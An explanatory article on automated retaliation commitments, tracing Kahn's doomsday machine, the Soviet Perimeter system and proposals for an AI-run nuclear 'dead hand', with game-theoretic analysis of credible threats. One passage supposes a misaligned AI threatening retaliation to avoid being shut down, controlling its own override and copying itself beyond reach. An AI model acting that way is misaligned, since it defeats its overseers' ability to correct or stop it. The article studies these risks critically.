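# Automated retaliation commitments between rival AI systems and the risk of accidental triggering

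## What is an automated retaliation commitment between rival AI systems?

An automated retaliation commitment is a mechanism that its owner sets up in advance to strike back when it detects a specified condition, without anyone making a further decision. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where planners feared that a surprise attack might kill a government's leaders before they could order a response. It matters for AI because AI systems could both detect the condition and retaliate, and because they might one day be the rivals themselves.

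Take a simple case. Two AI systems, A and B, each control valuable infrastructure: data centres, a power grid, a payments network. Each could cripple the other with a cyberattack. System A announces that if it loses 30 per cent of its data centres within an hour, software already in place will attack B's data centres, and nobody will have to give the order. (The numbers are only illustrations.)

A is attempting deterrence, which means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains by acting. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research institute RAND, distinguished three kinds: deterring a direct attack on one's own country, deterring very provocative acts short of that, and deterring smaller acts by making them unprofitable through limited responses. A's threat is the first kind,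 which is the easiest to believe. Kahn thought a threat of mutual destruction would convince nobody if it was meant to deter anything less than a direct attack, even if the threatener was sincere.

A threat deters only if it is credible, meaning the other side believes that the threatener will carry it out. Once B has attacked, hitting back restores none of A's data centres and may provoke a further attack, so B can reasonably guess that A will not retaliate. A's software is meant to stop A from backing down. It is a commitment device, which is anything that removes or penalises an agent's option to go back on its word. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use a similar definition and point out that the same ability that lets an AI system bind itself to erase private data also lets it bind itself to a threat.

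A second strike is retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. A's retaliation has to be a second strike because the software acts only after A has lost nearly a third of its data centres. A first strike, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the term, is a pre-emptive attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, and it need not involve nuclear weapons. The trigger is the condition that starts retaliation, together with the sensors and the rule that test for it.

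No automated retaliation commitment between AI systems is publicly known. The closest published proposals appear in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to overrun them. One is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an adversary's aggression. Another, "automatic degradation", would lock or destroy key American assets if sensors detected an American first strike, so the punishment would fall on the mechanism's owner. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls both ideas speculative and places them far outside normal national security policy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, likewise treats automated retaliation as hypothetical. Evidence on how such a commitment would behave therefore has to come from nuclear history, game theory, survey experiments and tests of current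 AI models.

Automated retaliation commitments differ from "mutual assured AI malfunction", a similar proposal that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines. Under that proposal, states would deter each other from racing towards dominant AI by threatening to sabotage AI projects that attempt it, and people would still decide whether to strike.

### The parts of the mechanism

An automated retaliation commitment needs sensors, a decision rule, a means of retaliation and a public announcement. It may also have an override, which is a way to stop the retaliation after the trigger condition has been met.

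The sensors might just be a signal that each data centre sends every few seconds. Without them, the software could not detect an attack, and A would depend on somebody surviving to report it. But the loss of a signal alone is not enough to establish that B has attacked, because a flood, a power cut or a bad software update would also stop it.

The decision rule turns sensor readings into a yes or a no. Without it, A would have only an ordinary warning system, and someone would still have to decide how to respond. A's rule has a threshold (30 per cent), a time window (one hour) and a target (B), but no test of whether B was responsible. Adding one would mean automating attribution, the work of finding out who carried out an attack, which is much harder than counting silent data centres. *Demonstrating Restraint* draws a similar contrast for weapons. A weapon that must stay inside a certain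 area only has to work out where it is, whereas a weapon that may fire only in self-defence has to classify a complicated situation correctly while both its owner and its enemy may have reasons to deceive it.

The means of retaliation must still work after the attack. If all of A's attack software sits in the data centres that B destroys first, A cannot carry out its threat. Unlike missiles, cyberweapons also stop working if B repairs the flaw they exploit, so A cannot easily show B what it has.

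A could retaliate without an override, but then nobody could correct a false alarm, in which the system detects an attack that has not happened. If A keeps the override, B may hope that A will lose its nerve, or may try to seize the override. The designers of automatic sanctions have faced a version of this choice. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if one participant complained, United Nations sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses this as a precedent for automatic punishment and leaves open whether an AI version should have a similar way out. A powerful state might use it to escape punishment, but without it a mistaken detection could lead to disaster.

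A's software can deter B only if B knows about it, which is why A announces it publicly. If B attacks without knowing, the software will add a second catastrophe to the first without having had any chance of preventing either. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats a standard illustration from game theory, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the car. This works only because the other driver sees it happen. Secretly disconnecting the wheel would take away the first driver's ability to swerve without giving the other any new reason to do so.

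### From a live decision to an irrevocable one

Retaliation can be more or less automatic, and most of the disagreement about it is over how much automation is safe.

| Degree of automation | Who decides on retaliation, and when | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision at the time | Leaders, after the attack | The leaders give no order |
| Delegation | Officers or an AI system, after the attack, using authority that leaders gave them earlier | Whoever holds the authority holds back |
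| Automatic with an override | Whoever wrote the rule, before the attack | Someone uses the override in time |
| Irrevocable | Whoever wrote the rule, before the attack | Nothing, including the owner |

The important distinction is between delegating the decision to retaliate and making retaliation automatic. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." On this view, a false alarm or a misunderstanding could lead to war only if it led someone to decide on war, so preventing war required constraining decisions as well as preventing accidents. Automatic retaliation removes the decision that would follow an accident. The only decision left is the one to write the rule, perhaps made years earlier by people who could not know what the accident would look like.

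AI blurs this distinction somewhat. If A's owners have an AI model weigh the evidence after an attack, they have delegated a judgement, and the model might decide that B was not to blame. A fixed rule leaves no judgement to be made after the attack. An announcement that "the AI will respond" could describe either arrangement, and B would have reason to treat the two very differently.

The formal power to override an automated system may also make little difference in practice. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but chose to trust it. Hammond and colleagues also cite the Soviet Perimeter system, built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership could no longer order one, as the main historical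 example of automated deterrence.

In the table's terms, a state can also make its signalling automatic while leaving retaliation as a decision at the time. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) considers governments that commit in advance, by law or by algorithm, to take costly and visible actions when conditions worsen, such as raising alert levels or expending ammunition without causing casualties. Such a government gives up some discretion over how it signals its resolve but still chooses whether to fight.

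### Kahn's doomsday machine

The most extreme example is a device that Kahn invented to argue against it. He described it in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, in a passage later reprinted as *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014). He supposed that the United States could, for perhaps $10 billion, build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its builders would protect it, possibly by burying it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer linked by reliable communication lines to hundreds of sensors across the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device and destroy the Earth.

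Kahn thought that this machine looked like the ideal deterrent against direct attack, apart from the risk of coding errors, which he called an important technical consideration. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) reproduces his book's list of six qualities that a deterrent should have: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine does very well on the first three. Its price is also modest compared with the defence budget of close to $100 billion a year that Kahn expected the United States to adopt if it suffered a humiliating defeat over Berlin.

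The doomsday machine fails as a deterrent because it cannot be adequately controlled. Kahn accepted that it maximized the chance that deterrence would work, but he said one must still consider what happens if deterrence fails. The machine then "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. He did not think that putting people in charge of the switch would solve the problem, since no government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

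Kahn also objected that many people would regard building the machine as the most provocative thing an opponent could do short of attacking, and that some would find it worse than an attack. He thought the problem would be worse if the machine also responded to acts other than direct attack. He imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", which would have a computer with extensive information about world affairs and would destroy the world if the Soviet Union committed any act on a published list. The Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own list, and each list would probably begin by banning the other side's machine.

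System A's threat is far smaller than this. It is closer to a third device in the same passage, the "Homicide Pact Machine", under which the two sides automatically destroy each other, but not the whole world, if deterrence fails. Kahn considered its drawbacks similar but less extreme. He also considered it dangerous because some people no longer found the idea bizarre. Similarly, a government that would never build a doomsday machine might well approve software that disables a rival's data centres, although the software has the same structure and no one could stop it either.

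### Rivals with owners and rivals without

Kahn expected both superpowers to reject the machine, partly because both were status quo powers with much to lose, and the Soviets also hoped to gain more without great risk. Whether that reasoning applies to A and B depends on whose interests they serve.

If A and B each work faithfully for a state or a company, they stand to lose what their owners stand to lose, such as cities, armed forces, chips or revenue. A threat against B works by frightening B's owner, who can order B to hold back. This is a familiar kind of deterrence, carried out with faster machinery. As Hammond and colleagues observe, AI agents that do exactly what their owners want can still come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge.

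A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, has no owner to threaten. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that a powerful AI outside human control would have different motives from the states and groups that defence planners are used to, and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". They point to early signs that models could copy themselves onto other computers. Threatening to destroy one copy would do little to deter a system that has many others.

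In principle, an opponent may be able to threaten an AI system through the resources it needs. Almost any goal takes computing power, electricity and time to pursue, and a system that cares about its goal has reason to protect all of these. Making such a threat would be difficult in practice because the opponent would have to know what the system wants and where its copies are.

A misaligned system could also make the threat itself, for instance to stop people from shutting it down. Several of the restraints Kahn relied on would then be missing. He counted on officials' repugnance at a device aimed at their own population, but a misaligned system has no population. In a passage Wohlstetter quotes, he worried about technologically advanced nations that were "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all", and a system that expects to be deleted if it does nothing might fit that description.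 An override would also be less reassuring, because the system itself might control it.

B's owner may not be able to tell which kind of rival A is. A system can appear to work for a state while pursuing its own aims, and A's government may wrongly believe that it controls A's threats.

### People on neither side

Most of the people A's retaliation would hurt are not involved in the dispute. B's data centres might process hospital records and wages for a dozen countries, and cutting their power could also cut power to everyone else on the same grid. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent can use a commitment device to shift risks onto others and so behave less responsibly than it otherwise would. People outside the dispute would suffer some of the harm if A's threat failed, even though A gets whatever protection it brings.

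Nuclear planning shows how badly the parties can misjudge the harm that retaliation would cause. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American war plans around 1961, writes in an extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected those plans to kill some 600 million people. He says they would have killed nearly everyone alive, about three billion people, because smoke from burning cities would have blocked sunlight and ruined harvests worldwide. A cyberattack on data centres has no known effect on that scale. The comparison is relevant if the automatic reply involves nuclear or biological weapons, or if it starts a wider war.

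*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario for such a war. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations write increasingly strict defence policies directly into fleets of drones. The fleets answer each small violation with a larger one, and they can keep fighting even as the people they were built to defend die out. The paper does not estimate how likely this is, but the scenario shows that the harm could continue after nobody is left who wants the fight to go on.

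Kahn thought that even a justified threat against the Soviet Union gave the United States no right to threaten neutral countries with near annihilation. In a passage that Wohlstetter reproduces, he wrote that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people felt that "it is their world" but did not feel that it was their quarrel.

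## How did the Soviet Perimeter system work, and why do some want a new one?

In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a partly automatic system for launching its nuclear missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders, although Kahn had expected both superpowers to reject the doomsday machine. According to most accounts, a few officers in a bunker would make the final decision. Public knowledge of Perimeter comes mainly from former Soviet officers who spoke to American researchers and journalists, and the accounts disagree on some important points.

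### The fear of decapitation

Soviet leaders feared "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman, a Washington Post journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, described this fear in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). In the late 1970s NATO was preparing to station American Pershing II missiles in Germany, which the Kremlin thought could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a secret directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet political leadership a target. According to Hoffman, American officials leaked that part so that Soviet leaders would know.

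These events help explain why the Soviet Union finished Perimeter, but not why it began the project. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, an essay that relies heavily on Hoffman's book, dates the first research to 1974, six years before the directive. Beudot also points to the state of the leaders. Leonid Brezhnev dreaded having to decide on a retaliatory strike, and Konstantin Chernenko spent most of his time in office in a hospital bed, so neither was well placed to make the decision in six minutes.

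The military also had reason to doubt that a launch order would work. In exercises, many officers who received one called headquarters to confirm it, but headquarters might not survive a real attack.

### From activation to launch

A leader who received warning of an imminent attack would first switch on Perimeter. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the newspaper article that revealed the system to the American public, described this step as a "fail deadly" message from the general staff, the highest military body, to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which the general staff normally kept to itself so that lower ranks could not launch without permission. Once the station had them, it could order a launch without hearing from the general staff again.

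Sensors then monitored Soviet soil for nuclear explosions by measuring ground tremors, radiation, light and air pressure. Perimeter also checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it detected explosions and could not reach the leadership, the authority to launch passed to three or four duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground. According to Hoffman, their checklist had three questions: was the system switched on, had all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders stopped, and was there seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes?

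A second version comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel and communications specialist who helped build Perimeter and later talked at length to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), a report on Thompson's work, lists four steps: officials turn the system on, the sensors detect a nuclear attack, the system tries to contact political and military leaders, and if it cannot reach them, it determines that it is time to retaliate. The two versions agree in substance, since the fourth step follows from the other three.

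If the officers chose to retaliate, they would launch command rockets carrying radio transmitters. The rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting launch orders directly to the missiles, which would fire even if their crews were dead. According to Beudot, the Soviet Union had 1,398 intercontinental missile launchers in 1985, with more than 6,400 warheads.

The Soviet military tested this chain on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated the radio station, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which left its silo and flew towards a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and Blair writes that they looked like an unremarkable test.

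Requiring several conditions at once gave some protection against mistakes, because neither a broken cable nor an earthquake produces radiation or a flash of light. But the conditions were not independent. A single accidental nuclear explosion near the Kremlin while Perimeter was switched on could have set off the sensors and cut the communication lines at the same moment.

### Where the accounts conflict

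Blair and Hoffman disagree about the role of the people in the bunker. In Blair's account, a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures", and everything else was automatic. In Hoffman's, the officers had the authority to launch and could presumably decline to use it. Hoffman says Soviet planners also drew up a fully automatic version, which he says was the real "Dead Hand", but rejected it because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) side with Hoffman in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describing a system that automatically handed launch authority to a lower-level official.

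These accounts rely partly on the same source. Yarynich spoke to Thompson and Hoffman, and Hoffman wrote in an obituary of Yarynich (West Hawaii Today, 2012) that Yarynich had also given Blair key details in the early 1990s. Blair did interview other Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated parts of what they told him. Still, Hoffman's version is probably better, because Yarynich was cautious when he first talked to Blair but had published his own book on nuclear command by the time Hoffman wrote.

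The difference may matter less than it seems. Beudot reports Hoffman's worry that a well-drilled crew would "naturally push the button" once the checklist was complete. If so, the officers would have behaved much like the mechanical team Blair described and the missile defence operators in Iraq who never used their override. Yarynich was more hopeful. He called the crew a "last layer of sanity" and thought officers might see no point in launching when half the globe was already destroyed. Exercises can't settle the question, because the crews taking part know that the world outside has not been destroyed.

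Hoffman writes that Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, but Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, place its deployment "sometime in the late 1980s". The earlier date is more convincing, given the successful test in 1984 and Hoffman's access to a man who worked on the final stage.

Accounts differ on the more important question of whether Perimeter was always armed. Beudot describes it as on permanent alert, whereas Hoffman and Blair both describe it as deliberately activated in a crisis. A system that leaders arm only in a crisis has far fewer chances to misfire than one that is always armed, although those chances come when everyone is expecting an attack.

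Perimeter probably still exists in some form. Blair reported in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that it was still in place but on lower alert. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s and has described the system as improved and functioning. Yesin was in a position to know, but Russia also benefits if its rivals believe the system works.

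The United States dealt with the same fear mostly by delegating. According to Blair, senior American commanders had authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions were almost the same as Perimeter's, but a general filled the role of the bunker crew. The Americans also built at least one device that could act without a human decision. Early B-52 bombers carried a system that would detonate their nuclear weapons if the crew was incapacitated and the aircraft fell below a set altitude.

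### A deterrent that nobody knew about

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter anyone. Yarynich told Hoffman that this was "utter stupidity". The secrecy was also dangerous. American policy in the 1980s was to let Soviet leaders know they were targets, in the hope of frightening them into restraint. If the United States had struck those leaders to try to paralyse the Soviet arsenal, the attack would have cut the lines to the Kremlin and set off nuclear explosions nearby, meeting two of Perimeter's three conditions for launch.

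Some of Perimeter's builders have said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, a purpose that did not depend on the Americans knowing about it. A leader who heard that missiles might be on their way could launch at once, and perhaps start a nuclear war over a false alarm, or wait, and perhaps die before giving the order. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow without him if the attack was real and that nothing would happen if the warning was false.

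This purpose fits the design, because Perimeter reacted to explosions, whereas the Soviet policy of "launch on warning" meant firing as soon as radars or satellites reported incoming missiles. Beudot lists the move away from launch on warning among Perimeter's main benefits. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, a follow-up in War on the Rocks to their 2019 article, Lowther and McGiffin likewise think Perimeter let Soviet leaders absorb a first strike and still be able to retaliate. They add that people disagree about why the Soviets built it.

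Perimeter's restraining purpose partly explains the secrecy. If only people in the Kremlin needed reassurance, the system could serve that purpose without Washington knowing about it. But publicity would not have defeated that purpose and would have added deterrence, so the Soviet Union must have had some further reason to stay silent. Hoffman, who admits he has no proof, suspects that Soviet officials feared the United States would target the system if it learned of it. This is plausible, since Perimeter depended on a small number of bunkers, antennas and command rockets.

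Restraint only partly explains Perimeter. Yarynich judged the secrecy by whether the system could deter, so at least one of its builders thought deterrence was part of its purpose. Perimeter also did not replace launch on warning, which Beudot describes as still a primary strategy of both Russia and the United States, so a nervous leader could always have ignored Perimeter and fired.

It is also unclear whether disclosure made any difference. Lowther and McGiffin write, without giving evidence, that after the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal to the Soviet Union that it would not target the leadership directly. That would be a success for automated deterrence. But Hoffman says the Americans did not know about the system until after the Soviet Union had collapsed, in which case there was no Soviet leadership left to reassure.

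### An American dead hand

In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States consider building its own automated system, based on AI. They start by arguing that warning time is shrinking. In the 1950s Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Intercontinental missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Hypersonic cruise missiles, which travel at least five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact, according to a RAND engineer they quote. Low-flying cruise missiles that are hard for radar to detect might leave even less. In that time the United States would have to detect the attack, have the president choose a response, and get the order to its forces.

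Lowther and McGiffin consider three other options. The United States could build forces better able to survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains, and decide on retaliation afterwards. It could strike first whenever intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own fast weapons close to its rivals, so that everyone would be equally frightened and more willing to negotiate. They see serious drawbacks in each. The first means accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the government, the second is "antithetical to American values", and the third fails if a single nuclear power refuses to take part.

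Under their fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They stress that this would be much more than a dead man's switch, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

Perimeter waited for bombs to explode and for the leadership to fall silent, and its existence gave leaders a reason not to launch on warning. Lowther and McGiffin's American system would automate launching on warning. It would act while the missiles were still in the air and the president might still be alive, so it would lack the best evidence that an attack is real.

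The follow-up, written five years later, explains that a new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and pick a response to each. In "manual" mode, the system would only speed up the processing of warnings and remind the president of the response he had chosen. In "automatic" mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and carry out the chosen response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, which would avoid the Soviet mistake of keeping Perimeter secret.

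To guard against error, Lowther and McGiffin also propose requiring several algorithms of different designs to agree before the system passes on an assessment, with a person stepping in if the algorithms disagree. They compare this to how the United States already checks a suspected missile launch with both infrared satellites and radar.

They have a point about the present arrangements. They say a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the facts and decide, and that presidents do not take part in the exercises that would prepare them. A decision made calmly in advance could well be better than one made by phone on the way to a bunker. But this supports the manual mode, which lets the president draw on earlier thinking and still depart from it.

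The automatic mode is harder to defend. An attack that resembles none of the scenarios still has a closest match, and the system would act on it. Algorithms of different designs may also make the same mistake if they all learn from the same data, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there are no data on fighting nuclear wars. Lowther and McGiffin concede something similar in their first article, where they contrast nuclear war with Go, which an AI system can learn by playing repeatedly. The human who steps in when the algorithms disagree would have less than the original six minutes to judge the hardest cases.

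Much of the early reaction was alarm. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described the idea as giving AI control over the launch button and noted its "eerie similarities" to older systems. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom the follow-up quotes, wanted a more technical debate. They thought that "that's crazy" was not a useful reply, but that calling for an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" was too vague to assess. Official opinion has since moved against the idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons.

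The best reply to Lowther and McGiffin is probably the first alternative they set aside, which is to ensure that enough weapons and enough people with authority would survive a first strike. The United States could then wait until it knew what had happened, and would not have to respond within six minutes. Perimeter's builders understood the value of waiting, and their system was a way to gain time. Surviving forces would not save the people killed in the first strike, but neither would an automatic launch, because retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight.

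Schwartz and Horowitz raise a different concern, that a state could use a dead hand to support aggression. Perimeter was meant to answer an attack on the Soviet Union itself, but a state could invade a neighbour and automate a nuclear threat against anyone who came to the neighbour's aid. An American system built for defence would not prevent this, and it might make automation look more acceptable.

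### Orlando's case for human judgement

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, made a broader case against automation in *Salvific User Error*, an article in the April–May 2026 issue of the journal *Survival*, which the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI has summarised. Orlando accepts that the dead hand has the great advantage of certainty, because the strikes will go ahead even if part of the command system fails. He also accepts that the time for a decision may fall to three minutes. But he draws on the strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling to argue that deterrence also needs time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, and that people supply all three.

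The "user error" in Orlando's title is a person's failure to follow the procedure. His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who broke procedure in 1983 when he decided not to report an apparent American attack because five missiles seemed too few for a real one. Orlando thinks that doubt, fear and caution of this kind keep deterrence from failing, and that automation would remove them as if they were defects.

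Some of his evidence about AI is weaker. He argues that small departures from routine can paralyse or fool AI systems, citing the CAPTCHA tests that websites use to tell people from machines and GPT-4's inability to explain its reasoning. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and far more capable models had appeared by the time his article did. A critic could reply that a future model might notice that five missiles are too few. But the argument from Petrov does not depend on how clever the machine is, because a state that automates retaliation to make it certain does not want a system that might decide against it.

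Orlando ends by conceding that probably no one could guarantee compliance with a ban on AI launch decisions, so nuclear states will never be sure that their rivals have not automated theirs. He thinks this uncertainty may strengthen deterrence, because an attacker has more reason to hold back if it suspects that a machine without conscience or hesitation will retaliate. He compares this to the "madman theory", the idea that a leader can gain from seeming irrational enough to carry out a terrible threat.

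If he is right, a state can get some of the benefit without building anything, because the suspicion alone deters attackers. Russia may already have this advantage, since outsiders cannot tell how much of Perimeter is running. But an attacker who wrongly dismisses the possibility gets no warning, which was the original problem with Perimeter. And a suspicion strong enough to deter one government might persuade another to build a real automated system.

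### What carries over to AI rivals

An attack might destroy the ability of System A, the AI system in the earlier example, to retaliate, which is the same basic problem the Soviet leadership faced. Much as Perimeter did, A could switch its commitment on only in a crisis and keep a separate route to its retaliatory software, as the command rockets provided for the missiles.

Perimeter's method of detecting an attack would work less well for A. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, gives off light and radiation, and raises the air pressure, and few other events do all of this. Lost communication was only one of Perimeter's conditions, but for A, machines that had stopped responding might be nearly all the evidence there is. It would also be harder for A to identify the attacker, since few countries could have launched a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1980s.

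A may also need automation less than the Soviet Union did. A first strike could have killed the Soviet leaders before they ordered retaliation, but if A can keep copies of itself where B cannot reach them, a surviving copy can spend days examining the evidence before deciding how to respond. This would give A a credible second strike without committing it to retaliate quickly or automatically, provided that B believes the copies exist and would be willing to retaliate.

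The bunker crew has no obvious equivalent. A's designers could give the final decision to an AI model that can refuse, but three copies of it in place of three officers would probably all reach the same answer from the same data, so the extra copies would add little protection against a mistake. People trained in the same drill may also think alike, as Hoffman feared, but Petrov's example suggests that some do not.

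AI rivals would have a stronger reason for secrecy than the Soviet Union had. Hoffman guesses that Soviet officials hid Perimeter because the Americans might have bombed it. If A disclosed a cyberweapon, B could disarm it without bombing anything. A could announce that it will retaliate without revealing how, but B would then have to take A's word for it.

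## Does automating retaliation make a threat more believable?

System A's threat to retaliate can fail even if System B knows that A's retaliatory software would survive any attack, because B may doubt that A would use it. Automation is meant to remove this doubt, and in theory it does so completely. The experimental evidence, which comes from people reacting to a nuclear threat, shows a smaller and less consistent effect.

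### A threat that A would rather not carry out

A two-step game shows where the doubt comes from. B first decides whether to attack. If B attacks, A decides whether to retaliate. The numbers are illustrative and measure how much better or worse off each side ends up than if nothing had happened.

| What happens | Result for B | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| B does not attack | 0 | 0 |
| B attacks and A does nothing | +5 | −50 |
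| B attacks and A retaliates | −100 | −60 |

We can solve such a game by working backwards from the last decision. Suppose B has attacked. A has already lost 50 and would lose another 10 by retaliating, perhaps because B would strike again. A prefers −50 to −60, so it does nothing. B can work this out in advance. It expects to gain 5 by attacking and nothing by holding back, so it attacks. A's ability to do B enormous damage doesn't deter B, because A will have no reason to use it once B has attacked.

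Now suppose that before the game starts, A installs software that retaliates whenever B attacks. A no longer has a decision to make. B gets 0 if it holds back and −100 if it attacks, so it holds back. A ends up with 0 instead of −50, and it never loses the extra 10 because the software never runs. A gains by giving up the option to do nothing, because B would have attacked expecting A to take that option.

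This result depends on the generous assumptions that B knows about the software and believes it will retaliate, that the software recognises an attack without error, and that B never attacks by mistake or out of desperation. If B attacks anyway, A ends up worse off than it would have been without the software.

### How likely does retaliation have to be?

A threat can deter B even if B is not certain that A will retaliate. If B thinks the chance of retaliation is p, it expects an attack to gain 5 with probability 1 − p and lose 100 with probability p, for an average of 5(1 − p) − 100p = 5 − 105p. This is negative when p is greater than 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent, which should be enough to stop B if it cares only about its average result.

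The 105 is the damage that retaliation does to B, taking it from +5 to −100. The threshold is B's gain from an unpunished attack divided by the damage from retaliation. If B stood to gain 50 instead of 5 and would still end up at −100 if punished, the threshold would be 50/150, or a third. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, derived a threshold of the same form. For a threat to work against an opponent who gains 1 by defying it and loses X if punished, the chance of punishment must exceed 1/(1 + X).

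A low threshold means that A's software could be quite unreliable and still deter B, but also that A may not need the software. If B thinks there is one chance in twenty that A would hit back out of anger or pride, B already has reason to hold back. Automation matters more when B also doubts A's ability to retaliate. Suppose B thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that A's cyberweapons would survive the attack and work, and a 10 per cent chance that A would choose to use them. The overall chance of retaliation is then 2 per cent, and B attacks. If A automates the decision, the chance rises to 20 per cent and B holds back. Automation doesn't make the weapons any more likely to work, so it adds no deterrence against a rival that doubts only the weapons.

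The calculation also assumes that A will not strike B if B holds back. Suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance that A's software will strike B even if B does nothing. Holding back is now worth −5 to B on average, and the threshold for deterring it doubles to 10/105, or about 9.5 per cent. B should care about how much an attack would add to the risk it already faces. If retaliation were equally likely whatever B did, even a terrible threat would give it no reason to hold back. Schelling made this point about nuclear weapons, arguing that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy him if he complies.

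### The steering wheel and the threat that leaves something to chance

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) traces the example of the two drivers and the discarded steering wheel to a book Schelling published in 1966. The drivers are playing Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to yield and both suffer most if neither does. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Kahn's *On Escalation* defined escalation as a "competition in risk-taking" and likened it to the same game.

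The New Statesman describes pretending to be drunk and throwing out the wheel as two ways in which it could be rational to appear irrational. An opponent may suspect that a driver who seems drunk will still swerve at the last moment, but a driver without a wheel can't swerve, however frightened he is. Automated retaliation is an attempt to remove the option of backing down, as throwing out the wheel does.

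Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation goes further than the usual ways of making a nuclear threat credible. A leader can stake his reputation on a public threat, put missiles on high alert or give junior officers the authority to launch, but someone still has to decide to use the weapons. Computers, they write, would not factor in whether using the weapons was irrational or enormously costly unless programmed to. They accept that automation would not eliminate human choice, because people would have to design the system and switch it on, and might be able to override it.

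Schelling also described a kind of threat that does not require certainty. Normally, he argued, a threatener has to say that he *will* act, because saying only that he *may* admits that he has kept the choice, and his opponent will guess that he will choose to spare himself. The exception is what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance", where the final decision is not entirely under the threatener's control. His main example was a crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union. Even if Soviet leaders were sure that Washington would never choose all-out war over a small provocation, with both sides' forces on alert, a false alarm or a panicking officer might start a war that neither government wanted. The Soviets would have to consider that risk before they provoked a crisis.

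Such a threat does less harm if it fails. Schelling imagined threatening an enemy with a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. If the enemy goes ahead anyway, the threatener has "nineteen-to-one odds of getting off without general war". That 5 per cent chance is just above the threshold in the game, so A could deter B by programming its software to retaliate at random after one attack in twenty. If B attacked regardless, A would end up with −50.5 on average instead of −60, and most of the time there would be no second catastrophe. But if B expected to gain 6 instead of 5, a 5 per cent chance would no longer be enough. Schelling warned that too much safety can weaken the threat.

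A threat to retaliate only with some probability can also stay credible after a test that provokes no retaliation. If A says it will certainly retaliate and then doesn't, B knows A was bluffing. But if A announces a one-in-twenty chance and nothing happens, B learns very little, because that was the likely result even if the threat was real. If B tested A's software twenty times, it would have about a 64 per cent chance of triggering retaliation at least once.

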